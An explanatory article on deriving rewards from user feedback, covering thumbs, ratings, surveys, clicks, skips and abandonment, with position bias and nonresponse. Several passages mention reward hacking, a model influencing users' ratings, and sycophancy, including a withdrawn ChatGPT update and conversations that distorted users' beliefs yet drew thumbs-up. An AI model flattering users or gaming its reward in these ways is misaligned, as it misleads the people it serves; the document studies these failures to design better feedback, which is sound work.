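# Deriving Rewards from User Feedback, Especially Negative Feedback

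## How user feedback becomes a reward

Companies that run music services, search engines, code editors and AI assistants train these systems partly on user behaviour. They log clicks, skips, copies, ratings and complaints, then convert them into rewards, numbers that are higher when an output served people better. A designer has to decide which events count, whether each one counts for or against the output, and how much weight it gets. Negative feedback is harder to convert because people rarely state it outright, and most behaviour that looks like disapproval also has an innocent explanation.

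Suppose that someone asks an AI assistant how to remove duplicate rows from a spreadsheet, and the assistant replies with a formula. The person might copy the formula, ask the same thing again in other words, press thumbs-down, or leave. A designer could score the four reactions like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the person does | Reward | Why | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
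| Copies the formula | +1 | It was worth taking away | The formula fails once pasted |
| Asks again in other words | −0.5 | The answer missed the request | The first question was unclear |
| Presses thumbs-down | −1 | A deliberate complaint | The tone annoyed them, though the formula works |
| Leaves | none | Nothing to go on | They got what they needed, or gave up |

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) has a language model read each user's reaction and score the assistant's attempt at 100, 80, 20 or 0, or mark it as unclear. Silence, moving on without comment, sarcasm and thanks for the effort alone all count as unclear. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which draws on conversations between senior software engineers and a coding assistant, treats every reply as a judgment on the previous answer and reads a restated request as a rejection. It separately records whether the engineer's judgment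 was fair. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion tool that logs a rejection if the programmer has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. Treating silence as rejection is easier to defend for a suggestion at the cursor, which one keystroke would accept, than for an answer that someone may have read and used without replying.

The "none" in the last row means the case is dropped from the training data, whereas a reward of zero would keep it in, ranked below a copy and above a thumbs-down.

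### Policies, rewards and reward models

A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, by which a system chooses what to show, say or do. The reward is the number that training tries to increase. Cursor Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit, makes a compact example. Its policy is the model that decides whether to show a suggestion and what to put in it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

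0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is better than nothing exactly when *p* is above 25%. So the penalty for a rejection sets how sure the model must be before it interrupts. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 the threshold would be 50%.

During training, the model varies its suggestions, programmers accept or reject them, and each update makes the better-rewarded choices more likely. The method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the version of the model being trained, so Cursor releases a new version and gathers the responses to it within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Holding back the weakest suggestions would account for part of that rise even if the rest had not improved.

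Cursor Tab's reward comes directly from users. A chat assistant often can't be trained this way, because during training it generates many answers that no user will see. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the reward an output deserves or would receive. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) describes the usual two stages. First, the reward model learns to map a prompt and a response to a single number. Then the assistant, called the policy, generates responses to prompts and is trained towards those that the reward model scores highly, often with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as. This training also favours responses that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

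### Learning from logged interactions

A recommender that learns from clicks is trained on a log of the items it showed. Each row records a user's recent history, an item, and whether the user clicked on it. The model learns to predict the chance of a click, and the service ranks new items by that prediction. The click model acts as the reward model, and the ranking rule is the policy. *Beyond Positive Signals* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the histories in such systems normally contain only clicks, purchases and completed views, although these made up 7.4% of the behaviour in one public dataset it used. Replacing part of the history with items that people had skipped or scrolled past, without lengthening it, raised a standard measure of how well a model ranks clicked items above unclicked ones by 1.9% to 9.6% across three datasets.

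Disapproval can also serve as a training target. A music recommender can learn from pairs of songs, one the listener liked and one it should rank lower. When no dislikes are recorded, the second song is often chosen at random, which makes the two so easy to tell apart that the recommender learns little. Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024), in *Hard Negative Sampling for Music Recommendation*, drew 40% of the second songs from those the listener had skipped or marked down. In a one-week test with eight million users of the music service Pandora, the rate of thumbs-up rose by 2.4% and completed plays by 0.8%. The comparison system had a different design and used no individual negative feedback, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from using real dislikes.

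A chat assistant's training run usually mixes feedback from users, who have their own purposes, and annotators, whom a company pays to judge outputs under written guidelines. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' preferences between pairs of responses. Meta also trained smaller models on production logs to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback, which Meta took as a sign that the response needed work. Only continuing and the thumbs-up proved reliable enough to keep, so Meta dropped the other three, including both signals of disapproval. It used the remaining two to help select good responses for the next round of training.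 Nie and colleagues report that user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, and they call the use of these signals in reinforcement learning (training by reward) an open question.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training rates each response on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like it, and that the weights given to these signals shape the result. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy.

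### Explicit or implicit, positive or negative

Explicit feedback is a judgment that a person gives on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-down or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is a judgment that the designer infers from something the person did or said for another purpose. Whether the judgment is favourable is a separate matter, and a music service can log all four combinations:

| | Positive | Negative |
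|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | The listener presses thumbs-up | The listener presses thumbs-down |
| **Implicit** | The listener plays the song | The listener skips the song |

The same goes for an assistant, with copying and rephrasing in the bottom row.

The two distinctions are easy to confuse, which can make the literature seem to contradict itself. Wang and colleagues write that implicit feedback contains no definite negatives, while Cheng and colleagues write that implicit negatives far outnumber explicit ones. Both are right about the signals they describe. Copying an answer can only count in its favour, and not copying it proves little. Skipping a song is an event in its own right, so a designer can count it against the song.

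A skip is weaker evidence than a thumbs-down. Mei and colleagues say that skips may share traits of positive and negative feedback, and that people may not bother to skip in situations such as driving or playing music at a party. Some listeners hardly ever skip, perhaps because they don't know how, so they may like a song less than their playing it suggests.

### What the log leaves out

Three quantities help to keep this straight. The true preference, *Y\**, is 1 if the person was in fact satisfied and 0 if not; the system never observes it. The second, *T*, is 1 if the person acts in a way that reveals their judgment and 0 if they do not, and the probability that *T* = 1 is the feedback propensity. Observed feedback, *Y*, is what the log records. For a positive-only signal such as copying, Wang and colleagues write

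*Y* = *Y\** × *T*

so that a copy appears only if the person was satisfied and also acted on it. That gives four cases:

| Satisfied (*Y\**) | Reveals it (*T*) | Example | Log (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Copies a good answer into a document | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Wanted something to copy, and passes over a bad answer | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Enjoys a good reply in casual conversation | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Dislikes a reply in casual conversation and moves on | 0 |

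In the second row, the person "reveals" a judgment even though the log is empty, because they would have copied a good answer and so rejected this one by not copying it. But the log is empty in three of the four cases, including one where the user was satisfied, so we can't identify the rejection from the log alone.

If the only button is a thumbs-down, a missing press is also ambiguous, because the person may have been satisfied or may never press buttons. Offering both buttons distinguishes satisfied from dissatisfied people when they give feedback, but not when they don't. An output that received no feedback is an unlabelled case, whatever the person thought of it.

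Treating every unlabelled case as a failure can badly distort estimates of how often an assistant fails. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers to factual questions and 1,000 replies in casual conversation, and 70% of each satisfy the user. Satisfied users copy 60% of the factual answers but only 5% of the casual replies, so the log records 420 copied answers and 35 copied replies. If every uncopied response counts as a failure, the failure rate appears to be 58% for factual questions and 96.5% for conversation, when it is actually 30% for both. A model trained on that log would learn to write in the style of a reference book. This error is called selection bias, and it arises because the cases with feedback differ systematically from the cases without it.

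More data of the same kind does not help separate satisfaction from propensity, because the copy rate gives only their product. A rate of 420 copies in 1,000 could mean that 42% of people were satisfied and all of them copied, or that 84% were satisfied and half of them copied. Telling these apart requires outside information or an assumption about who gives feedback, which is the starting point for methods that learn from unlabelled cases. The equation also assumes that a copy always means approval. Wang and colleagues name misclicks as an exception and leave them for later work.

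### From document search to chat logs

The idea began in document search. In the mid-1960s researchers introduced relevance feedback: the searcher marks some of the first results as relevant or not, and the system rewrites the query. With queries and documents as lists of word weights, the standard formula, due to J. J. Rocchio, is

new query = old query + β × (average relevant document) − γ × (average nonrelevant document)

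so the query moves towards what the searcher wanted and away from what they did not. Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, compared twelve methods on six document collections, assuming that the searcher had judged the top fifteen results. Rocchio's formula did best with β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25. Equal weights did worse, and so did ignoring the nonrelevant documents altogether. The best method overall used every relevant document and a single nonrelevant one, the highest-ranked. Negative feedback was thus worth having in small doses, even when its meaning was plain. Special-purpose uses aside, though, nobody had yet put relevance feedback to work on a large scale.

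Recommenders pooled ratings from many people. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) let readers of internet newsgroups rate articles, and predicted each reader's scores from the ratings of people who had agreed with that reader before. Ratings long dominated the research, and the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings of one to five stars, popularised that view of the field. Services, however, had far more data on behaviour than ratings. *Implicit data and collaborative filtering* (2013) describes Spotify's data as a huge table of how often each user had played each track. Every entry is known, and a zero means the user never played the track, but play counts don't directly show what users thought of the music. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, had already warned that purchases, viewing and browsing give little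 evidence of what people dislike. They proposed treating such data as signs of positive and negative preference with widely varying confidence, and used the method to recommend television shows.

Chat logs added language to the data, including complaints, corrections and repeated requests. They also shortened the time between receiving feedback and updating the model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which Cursor collects users' responses to its coding agent, turns them into rewards, retrains the agent and releases a new version, all in about five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, but a company can repeat the cycle several times a day, and errors in interpreting users' responses can compound just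 as quickly.

The problems in building such a loop arise in a rough order. The simplest way to get feedback is to ask people directly, with buttons, ratings and surveys. The next sources are users' behaviour and then the complaints and corrections in their conversations with assistants. After that, the designer has to account for users who give no feedback, first in a single dataset and then over repeated rounds of training, where each model influences the feedback that trains its successor. Only then can the designer combine the signals into one reward and train on a set of negative examples. The trained system needs to be checked for reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the designer wanted, and for attempts to influence users' ratings. Comparing user feedback with paid annotators' judgments then helps determine which judgments to leave to users.

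## Asking people directly with buttons, ratings and surveys

Building a reward starts with asking people directly, because their answers give a designer some measure of what they value. The designer can then test clicks, skips and watch time against that measure before relying on them. A skip, for example, should count against a song only if people tend to skip songs they dislike, and the way to find that out is to ask them. Watch time can fail such a test. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) studied a month of viewing on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, and found that people watched about the same proportion of the videos they flagged as unwanted as of the videos they didn't flag. A recommender that learned only from watch time would have missed those complaints.

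The trouble with asking is that few people answer, and those few are rarely a fair sample.

### Thumbs

A thumbs button usually sits beside each response, but pressing it is optional and people rarely do. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 people used Google's coding assistant over nine weeks and rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users of BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot, gave ratings more often. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of them used the thumbs buttons at some point, though only about 2% of the bot's messages received a thumbs-up and another 2% a thumbs-down.

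*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were the most likely to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Among the 78 who had never given feedback through the interface, the most common reason was not knowing that they could. The respondents were early adopters, many with a background in AI, so the survey's percentages don't apply to today's users.

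Suppose that an assistant gives 1,000 replies, of which 900 satisfy. If 1% of satisfied people and 10% of dissatisfied people press a button, the log shows 9 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. So 53% of the ratings are negative, when only 10% of people are dissatisfied. Reverse the two rates and the log shows 90 thumbs-up and a single thumbs-down. Now 1% of the ratings are negative, and the assistant looks almost flawless. Both results follow from the same relation:

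odds of a negative rating = odds of dissatisfaction × (feedback propensity of the dissatisfied ÷ feedback propensity of the satisfied)

The true odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 9, and dividing by 10 gives 1 to 90.

The ratio of propensities depends on who is using the product and on how the buttons look, so a company can't always trust even the direction in which its ratings move. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations that users of the assistant Claude had rated. Between late 2024 and late 2025, a growing share of these conversations had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from a change in who gave ratings.

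Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products and found feedback tools in 32. Nearly all of these asked for negative feedback, while requests for positive feedback were rarer or less detailed. In some products, the phone version asked only for complaints and the web version asked for praise as well, so the same opinions would produce different logs on different devices.

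A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is also ambiguous. When Frik and colleagues tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, people disagreed on whether they were rating the text just generated or the whole feature. Some of those who had to report a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, looked for a "report" option or customer support instead of using the thumbs. A count of thumbs-down can therefore leave out some of the worst failures.

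### Star ratings

A five-star scale allows finer distinctions than a thumbs up or down, though one of the eBay users complained of "too many shades of gray". People can usually choose whether to rate a song, a film or a support call, and their choice depends partly on how strongly they feel about it.

The classic evidence that people rate selectively comes from LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. For *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked listeners in 2006 to rate ten songs picked at random, then compared the results with ratings that 5,400 of the same listeners had earlier entered by choice. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. When someone had rated a song both times, the two ratings mostly agreed, so changes of mind don't explain the gap. Part of it arose because LaunchCast played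 people more of what they had rated highly, but listeners also chose what to rate: 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, against 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. A missing rating on LaunchCast was therefore often a sign of indifference.

Customers who don't rate a service may be less satisfied than those who do. Samsung's support service invited customers to give one to five stars at the end of each online chat, and 16.2% did. Of these, 79.7% gave three stars or more. In *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, Park, Cha and Rhim (2018) trained a model to predict dissatisfaction from the words and pauses in the rated chats, then ran it on the unrated ones. It predicted three stars or more for only 45.5% of these. Combining the two groups gives about 51% for all customers, far below the 80% among those who left ratings. This estimate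 assumes that a given conversation reflects the same level of satisfaction whether or not the customer rates it. Confirming that would require answers from some of the customers who left no rating.

### "Not interested" buttons and written complaints

People press "Not interested" or "Do not recommend" when an item bothers them enough to go looking for the option. About 29% of the Kuaishou users in De Toni and colleagues' data flagged at least one video during the month, and 60% of those flagged no more than one video per 1,000 they saw. The options take several taps to reach, which the researchers suggest puts people off. Some people also don't know that the buttons exist. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 American YouTube users for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* and found that 44% had never heard of "Not interested".

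A video that a user hasn't flagged may still be unwelcome. Around 8% of the Kuaishou users who flagged anything flagged a video when they saw it again, after not flagging it the first time.

When people do press a negative feedback button, they may only be objecting to seeing the item at that moment. One of 15 people interviewed for *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) watched horror during the day but hated being shown it at night. A recommender that treated a late-night press as a dislike of horror would remove something this person enjoys.

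Written complaints are more specific, which makes it easy to read too much into them. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compares comments with overall ratings in two product surveys. Many people who gave high ratings also left a negative comment, probably hoping the company would fix a particular fault. Happy customers with no fault to report wrote little. Giving every critical comment a reward of −1 would therefore penalize products that their users liked.

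### Surveys shown at random

With a survey, the service chooses whom to ask, about which item and when. If it chooses at random, the people who see the question are a fair sample of users, but those who answer it may not be.

Kuaishou's survey has a single question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", with the options Satisfied, Dissatisfied and Uncertain. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that it appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of people respond, which yields less than one answer per 10,000 views. Low response rates are not unusual. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) puts the average for online surveys at 0.75%. If 2% of people answer and a tenth of them are dissatisfied, the true share among everyone asked could in principle be anywhere from 0.2% to 98.2%.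 Narrowing that range requires either an assumption about the 98% who didn't answer or a way to reach them.

The timing of the question also biases the results. Kuaishou waits to ask until a person has watched seven seconds or half the video, so that they have seen enough to judge it. This excludes the videos that people rejected immediately, which probably makes the service look better than it is.

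TikTok also puts surveys in its feed, asking whether people liked a video or found it inappropriate. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that some users answer often and others hardly ever, and that a person's past answers are among the best predictors of whether they will answer again. After one TikTok update, complaints about sexual content fell by 1.44% in the raw answers, but by 3.9% once the researchers gave more weight to people who seldom respond. They did not have a way to correct for people who tap an answer at random.

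Nonresponse can also bias a randomised experiment, in which a company assigns users to two versions of a product and surveys both groups. In *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019) simulated such an experiment with 10,000 people, whom they set to be equally satisfied with both versions. In one group 15% answered and in the other 9%, and willingness to answer was related to satisfaction. The survey still showed a difference of 7 percentage points in satisfaction.

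Some corrections helped more than others. Weighting the answers by propensity to respond still left an average error of almost 6 points. Predicting everyone's satisfaction from their characteristics brought the average error close to zero, but only when the researchers used the exact characteristics that drove both satisfaction and response. Even then, single runs could still have large errors. With rougher versions of those characteristics, the average error was 3 points.

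### Facebook's survey model

Surveys collect too few answers to score every video directly, so a service that wants to use them in ranking has to predict the rest. In January 2026, Meta's engineers described on Facebook's engineering blog how they do this for Reels, the platform's short videos.

Each day the service picks viewing sessions at random and asks one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The engineers collect thousands of answers daily and weight them to correct for sampling and nonresponse. They reduce each answer to a yes or a no, which simplifies the model and removes some of the noise in how people use the scale, but also discards the difference between a mild yes and an emphatic one.

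A few thousand answers a day are too few to train a large recommender well, so the engineers trained a small model on top of the large one Reels already had, which predicts several kinds of engagement for each video. The small model takes those predictions as inputs, along with some features of the user and the video, and estimates the probability that the user would call the video a match. It only has to learn how predicted engagement relates to stated interest, which takes far less data than learning people's tastes from scratch.

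The engineers compared it with the rule of thumb they had previously used to guess interests, taking the survey answers as the truth:

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all videos classified correctly) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that people called matches) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of actual matches that were predicted) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

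These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were matches. In every 1,000 videos, the old rule found 178 of roughly 393 matches and wrongly picked 191 others, while the survey model found 260 and wrongly picked 151. Calling every video a mismatch would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. Meta could not have discovered this from engagement data alone. The survey model is clearly better, although more than a third of its predicted matches are wrong.

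Reels first uses the predictions to help build a profile of each person's interests and find candidate videos. In the final ranking, a video with a high predicted match gets a modest boost, and one with a low predicted match moves down. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, violations of content rules fell by 0.34%, and retention (how reliably people come back) improved.

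### Asking whether people want to come back

A video can match someone's interests without making them want another. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta) compared three survey questions in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Two were the question about interests and "Was this video worth your time?" The new one, which gives the study its name, asked how likely people were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Each question received between 59,000 and 76,000 answers. The surveys appeared at random, even after skipped videos, which avoids the gap in Kuaishou's design.

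The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would return the next day. A model using the past 28 days of activity, that day's behaviour, and details of the user and video was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, but adding either of the other answers made no significant difference. For people with little history on the platform, the answer about returning also improved how well the model ranked returning users above the rest, from 0.63 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

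The wording of the question clearly matters. Answers to the three questions tended to agree (the correlations with the new one were 0.63 and 0.58), but only the question about coming back helped to predict whether people returned the next day, which is not very surprising. Someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" whatever they thought of the video, and controlling for past activity removes only part of that effect. The study provides good evidence that the question predicts return, but weaker evidence that it captures the value of a video better than asking whether it was worth the time.

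Bakhshi and colleagues used the answers in ranking by training a simple model to predict them. They left out neutral responses because these made the model less accurate. A video moved up when the predicted probability of a positive answer exceeded 0.76 and down when it fell below 0.38. Over a 14-day test, "Not interested" presses fell by 2.6% and reports of content by 1.36%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. The researchers say that next-day prediction and a two-week test don't establish any longer-term benefit to users.

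### What tests of engagement and retention leave open

Companies like to judge a change by engagement and retention because they can measure both for every user without asking them anything, and because more use brings in more revenue. But people return to an app out of habit or boredom as well as because they value it, and the session count is the same either way. An experiment that compares two versions of a feed can show which one people use more, but not whether they would have been happier spending less time on either.

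The higher survey ratings on Reels are better evidence than the higher engagement. But Meta had trained the model to predict answers to a survey about interests, so the improvement in ratings mainly confirms that the model did what it was trained to do. It doesn't show that matching people's interests was the right goal. Neither Meta team reports asking people weeks later whether they were glad of the time they had spent.

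People may later regret acting on a response. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, judgments or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. They also found people who regretted sending personal messages Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A rating given when the draft appeared would have come too early to record that regret. These people were still talking to Claude when they expressed it, so a measure of continued use would have counted them as satisfied.

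### Designing a survey that can serve as a yardstick

The designer has to decide which judgment to measure before writing the question, because no single question covers them all. The example wording for regret below is invented.

| Judgment | Possible question | When to ask | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment now | "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Straight afterwards | Later regret |
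| Match to interests | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Straight afterwards | A poor video on a favourite subject |
| Wish to return | How likely are you to come back for more like this? | Straight afterwards | Habits that people would rather break |
| Regret | Looking back, are you glad you watched this? | Days later | Videos that people have forgotten |

A workable procedure runs as follows.

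1. Write one question about one output, and show that output beside the question so that nobody has to guess what they are rating.
2. Try the wording on a few people. Bakhshi and colleagues held half-hour interviews with eight, asking what the question meant to them, which video they had in mind, how they chose an answer and whether the options suited them.
3. Select outputs at random, before knowing how the user will react, and include the ones that people skip or abandon.
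4. Offer a neutral or "uncertain" option, let people dismiss the survey easily, and use the same layout on phones and computers.
5. Work out how many answers the survey needs. Measuring a dissatisfaction rate of about 10% to within one percentage point takes roughly 3,500 answers. At Kuaishou's rates, that means showing the survey at least 175,000 times, over some 35 million views. The one-point margin covers chance alone and makes no allowance for nonresponse.
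6. Log every survey shown, answered or not. Compare the people who answered with those who didn't, and in an experiment compare response rates between the groups. A gap like the 15% and 9% in Yildiz and colleagues' simulation is a reason to distrust the result.
7. Pursue a random sample of the people who ignored the survey, with a reminder or a small payment. Use the original answers, weighted for known differences between users, to predict what this sample will say. If the prediction is wrong, the weights are missing something that matters.
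8. Ask some people about the same output twice. Answers that often change between the two occasions may be careless, or the question may be unclear.
9. Keep a random share of the answers out of training and use them only for checking. A model trained on every answer leaves the designer with nothing independent to check it against.
10. Compare each behavioural signal with the answers held back. If 60% of people who skipped a video say they were dissatisfied, against 30% of those who watched it through, a skip carries some information but is far from a verdict. The comparison also needs repeating for different groups and settings, because the same skip may mean something else at a party.

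## Inferring approval and disapproval from behaviour

Nearly everyone who uses a service leaves a record of behaviour, including people who never press a feedback button or answer a survey. But people click, skip and leave for many reasons, and approval or disapproval is only one of them. Before turning a behaviour into a reward, a designer needs to know what else causes it and how closely it matches what people say when asked.

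### Clicks and position bias

A click usually means something looked promising. People decide whether to click based on a title, a picture or a short extract, so a click is better evidence about those than about the content itself. People also click on things they don't like. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti et al., 2022) cites a study of online news reading in which people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time.

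Clicks also depend on where an item appears. Items near the top of a list get more clicks partly because more people see them, which researchers call position bias. The usual model of it, the examination hypothesis, is

chance of a click = chance of looking at the item × chance of clicking after looking

where the second factor depends only on the item. Suppose that 20% of the people who look at a certain search result click on it. If 90% of people look at the top position and 30% at the sixth, the result has a click rate of 18% at the top and 6% in sixth place, though it is the same result. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) adds that the bias varies with the kind of information people want, so one correction per position won't suit every search.

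*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tracked the eyes of 29 students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked far more on the first. Google might have put the better result first, so a second phase swapped the top two results for some students without telling them. In 17 of the swapped searches, judges preferred the result shown second and the student clicked on just one of the two. In 10 of those 17, the student clicked on the result shown first. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people click on top results partly because they trust the ranking, and not only because they see those results more. When the whole list was reversed, students clicked on less relevant results, so a click partly reflects how a result compares with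 the others shown.

Joachims and colleagues concluded that clicks work better as comparisons than as approvals. If someone clicks on results 1, 3 and 5, a designer can infer that they preferred 3 to 2, and 5 to both 2 and 4, but can infer nothing about results 6 and 7. This is because users have probably seen and rejected a skipped result above the one they click, but may never have noticed an unclicked one below it. In the eye-tracking data, students had looked at the second result 83% of the time before clicking on the third, but at the fourth only 48% of the time.

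When a user skips a higher result and clicks a lower one, the click goes against the ranking, so trust in the ranking can't explain it. If we infer instead that a user prefers a clicked result to the one below it, that preference agrees with the existing order. Even if someone always clicked the first result without reading any, preferences inferred this second way would match the judges' 62.4% of the time, because Google's order was already fairly good.

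Preferences inferred by the rule about skipped results agreed with the judges' 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Reversing the list did not lower the rule's agreement with the judges (83.0%). The rule that compares a clicked result with the next one down agreed with them 84.1% of the time in the first phase but 70.0% on reversed lists. Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) later found that such preferences are also accurate across a chain of reworded searches.

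These rules may not hold for other layouts. Streaming services arrange films in rows that scroll sideways. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) analysed where 87 people looked while choosing a film from such a screen. People who clicked on a film had almost always looked at the visible films to its right, and often at the rows below. They may therefore have seen and rejected the unclicked films that come after the one they chose.

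Kang and colleagues also found that people who had looked at the second film in a row clicked on it 3.9% of the time when the row was at the top and 1.3% when it was sixth, although the rows were in random order. That contradicts the examination hypothesis. But everyone saw the same 30 screens, so part of the gap may come from which films happened to land in which row.

### Time spent and completion

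Time spent on a page usually indicates interest, and a common rule counts a click only if the person stays for at least 30 seconds. But people also spend longer on pages that are long or hard to read, and someone may stay because they can't find the answer. Joachims and colleagues cite one study in which reading time predicted interest in news stories. In another study they cite, reading time varied so much between people and tasks that it did not predict the relevance of search results.

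Video length distorts the signal, a problem known as duration bias. Suppose someone watches 9 seconds of a 10-second clip and 40 seconds of a four-minute video. The longer video has more watch time, but the clip has a higher completion rate (90% versus 17%). A recommender that learns from watch time will favour long videos, and one that learns from completion rate will favour short ones, regardless of what people think of them.

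A better comparison is with how long other people watch videos of the same length. If viewers typically watch 6 seconds of a 10-second clip and 60 seconds of a four-minute video, this person liked the clip more than the typical viewer did and the longer video less. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a measure based on this comparison, called watch-time gain.

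Even after correcting for length, watch time does not reliably indicate approval. On Kuaishou, as noted earlier, people watched about as much of the videos they flagged as unwanted as they did of other videos. A song can also play to the end after the listener has left the room. Completion is good evidence of approval only when the person was paying attention and could easily have stopped.

### Skips

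Skips are harder to interpret than any other common signal, but they are tempting as negative feedback because there are so many of them. The Pandora data that Mei and colleagues used had 13 skips for every thumbs-down.

The definition of a skip differs between services. Pan and colleagues use a three-second cut-off on Kuaishou, which is long enough to judge an opening shot but not a joke or an explanation. Swiping is also the normal way to move through a feed of short videos, so a quick swipe may mean only that the viewer thinks the next video might be better. Skipping a song is more deliberate because it often means reaching for a phone, and a listener who skips after two minutes has heard plenty of the song.

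Even a deliberate skip has several possible explanations. The clues below might help tell them apart, but a designer would need to test them.

| Reason for the skip | Clue in the log | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike | The person skips the same artist on different days and in different settings | Recommend less of the artist |
| Satiety | They have played the song many times this week | Rest the song for a while |
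| Familiarity | They skip it while looking for new music but play it elsewhere | Keep it out of discovery playlists |
| Change of mood | They skip several slow songs in a row, then play fast ones | Adjust this session only |

A fixed penalty per skip treats every skip as dislike. It could even penalise a listener's favourite songs the most, because the service plays them most often and so gives the listener more chances to skip them.

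How informative a skip is also depends on the listener's habits. Listeners in Spotify's data fall into two groups, those who play most songs and those who skip most songs. A skip from someone who skips one song in twenty is therefore more informative than one from someone who skips three in four.

Skips carry information on average. Cheng and colleagues predicted clicks better when they added skipped items to users' histories. Most of the gain came from labelling each item as positive or negative. They gained a little more by letting the model weigh each skip according to the item whose click it was predicting, since skipping one cookery video is more relevant to the next cookery video than to a football match. But they tested whether skips help to predict clicks, not whether people disliked what they skipped.

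Pan and colleagues came closer to testing that. They gave Kuaishou's recommender three signals from watch time, two positive and one for views under three seconds, and compared it for a week with a version without them, with about 12 million active users in each group. With the signals, viewing time was 0.16% higher, and people asked to see fewer similar videos 0.25% less often. They also gave 3,860 dislikes on a satisfaction questionnaire, compared with 3,921 in the other group. Two equally satisfied groups would differ by at least that much about half the time, so the questionnaire is almost no evidence of greater satisfaction. Because the test added all three signals together, it also can't show how much the signal for short views contributed.

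### Leaving a search without clicking

A person who clicks on no search results has often given up because the results looked useless. But someone who searches for the weather may read the forecast on the results page and leave satisfied. Search engines long treated both cases as failures. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, named the second case good abandonment, meaning that the results page met the person's need without a click or a new search.

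Li, Huffman and Tokuda examined abandoned searches on phones and computers in three locales. They found that a significant share were potentially good abandonments, in which the results page may have answered the question without a click. This share was higher on phones than on computers in every locale. Counting every abandoned search as −1 would therefore make the phone version look worse than it was. It would also penalise a search engine for answering questions directly.

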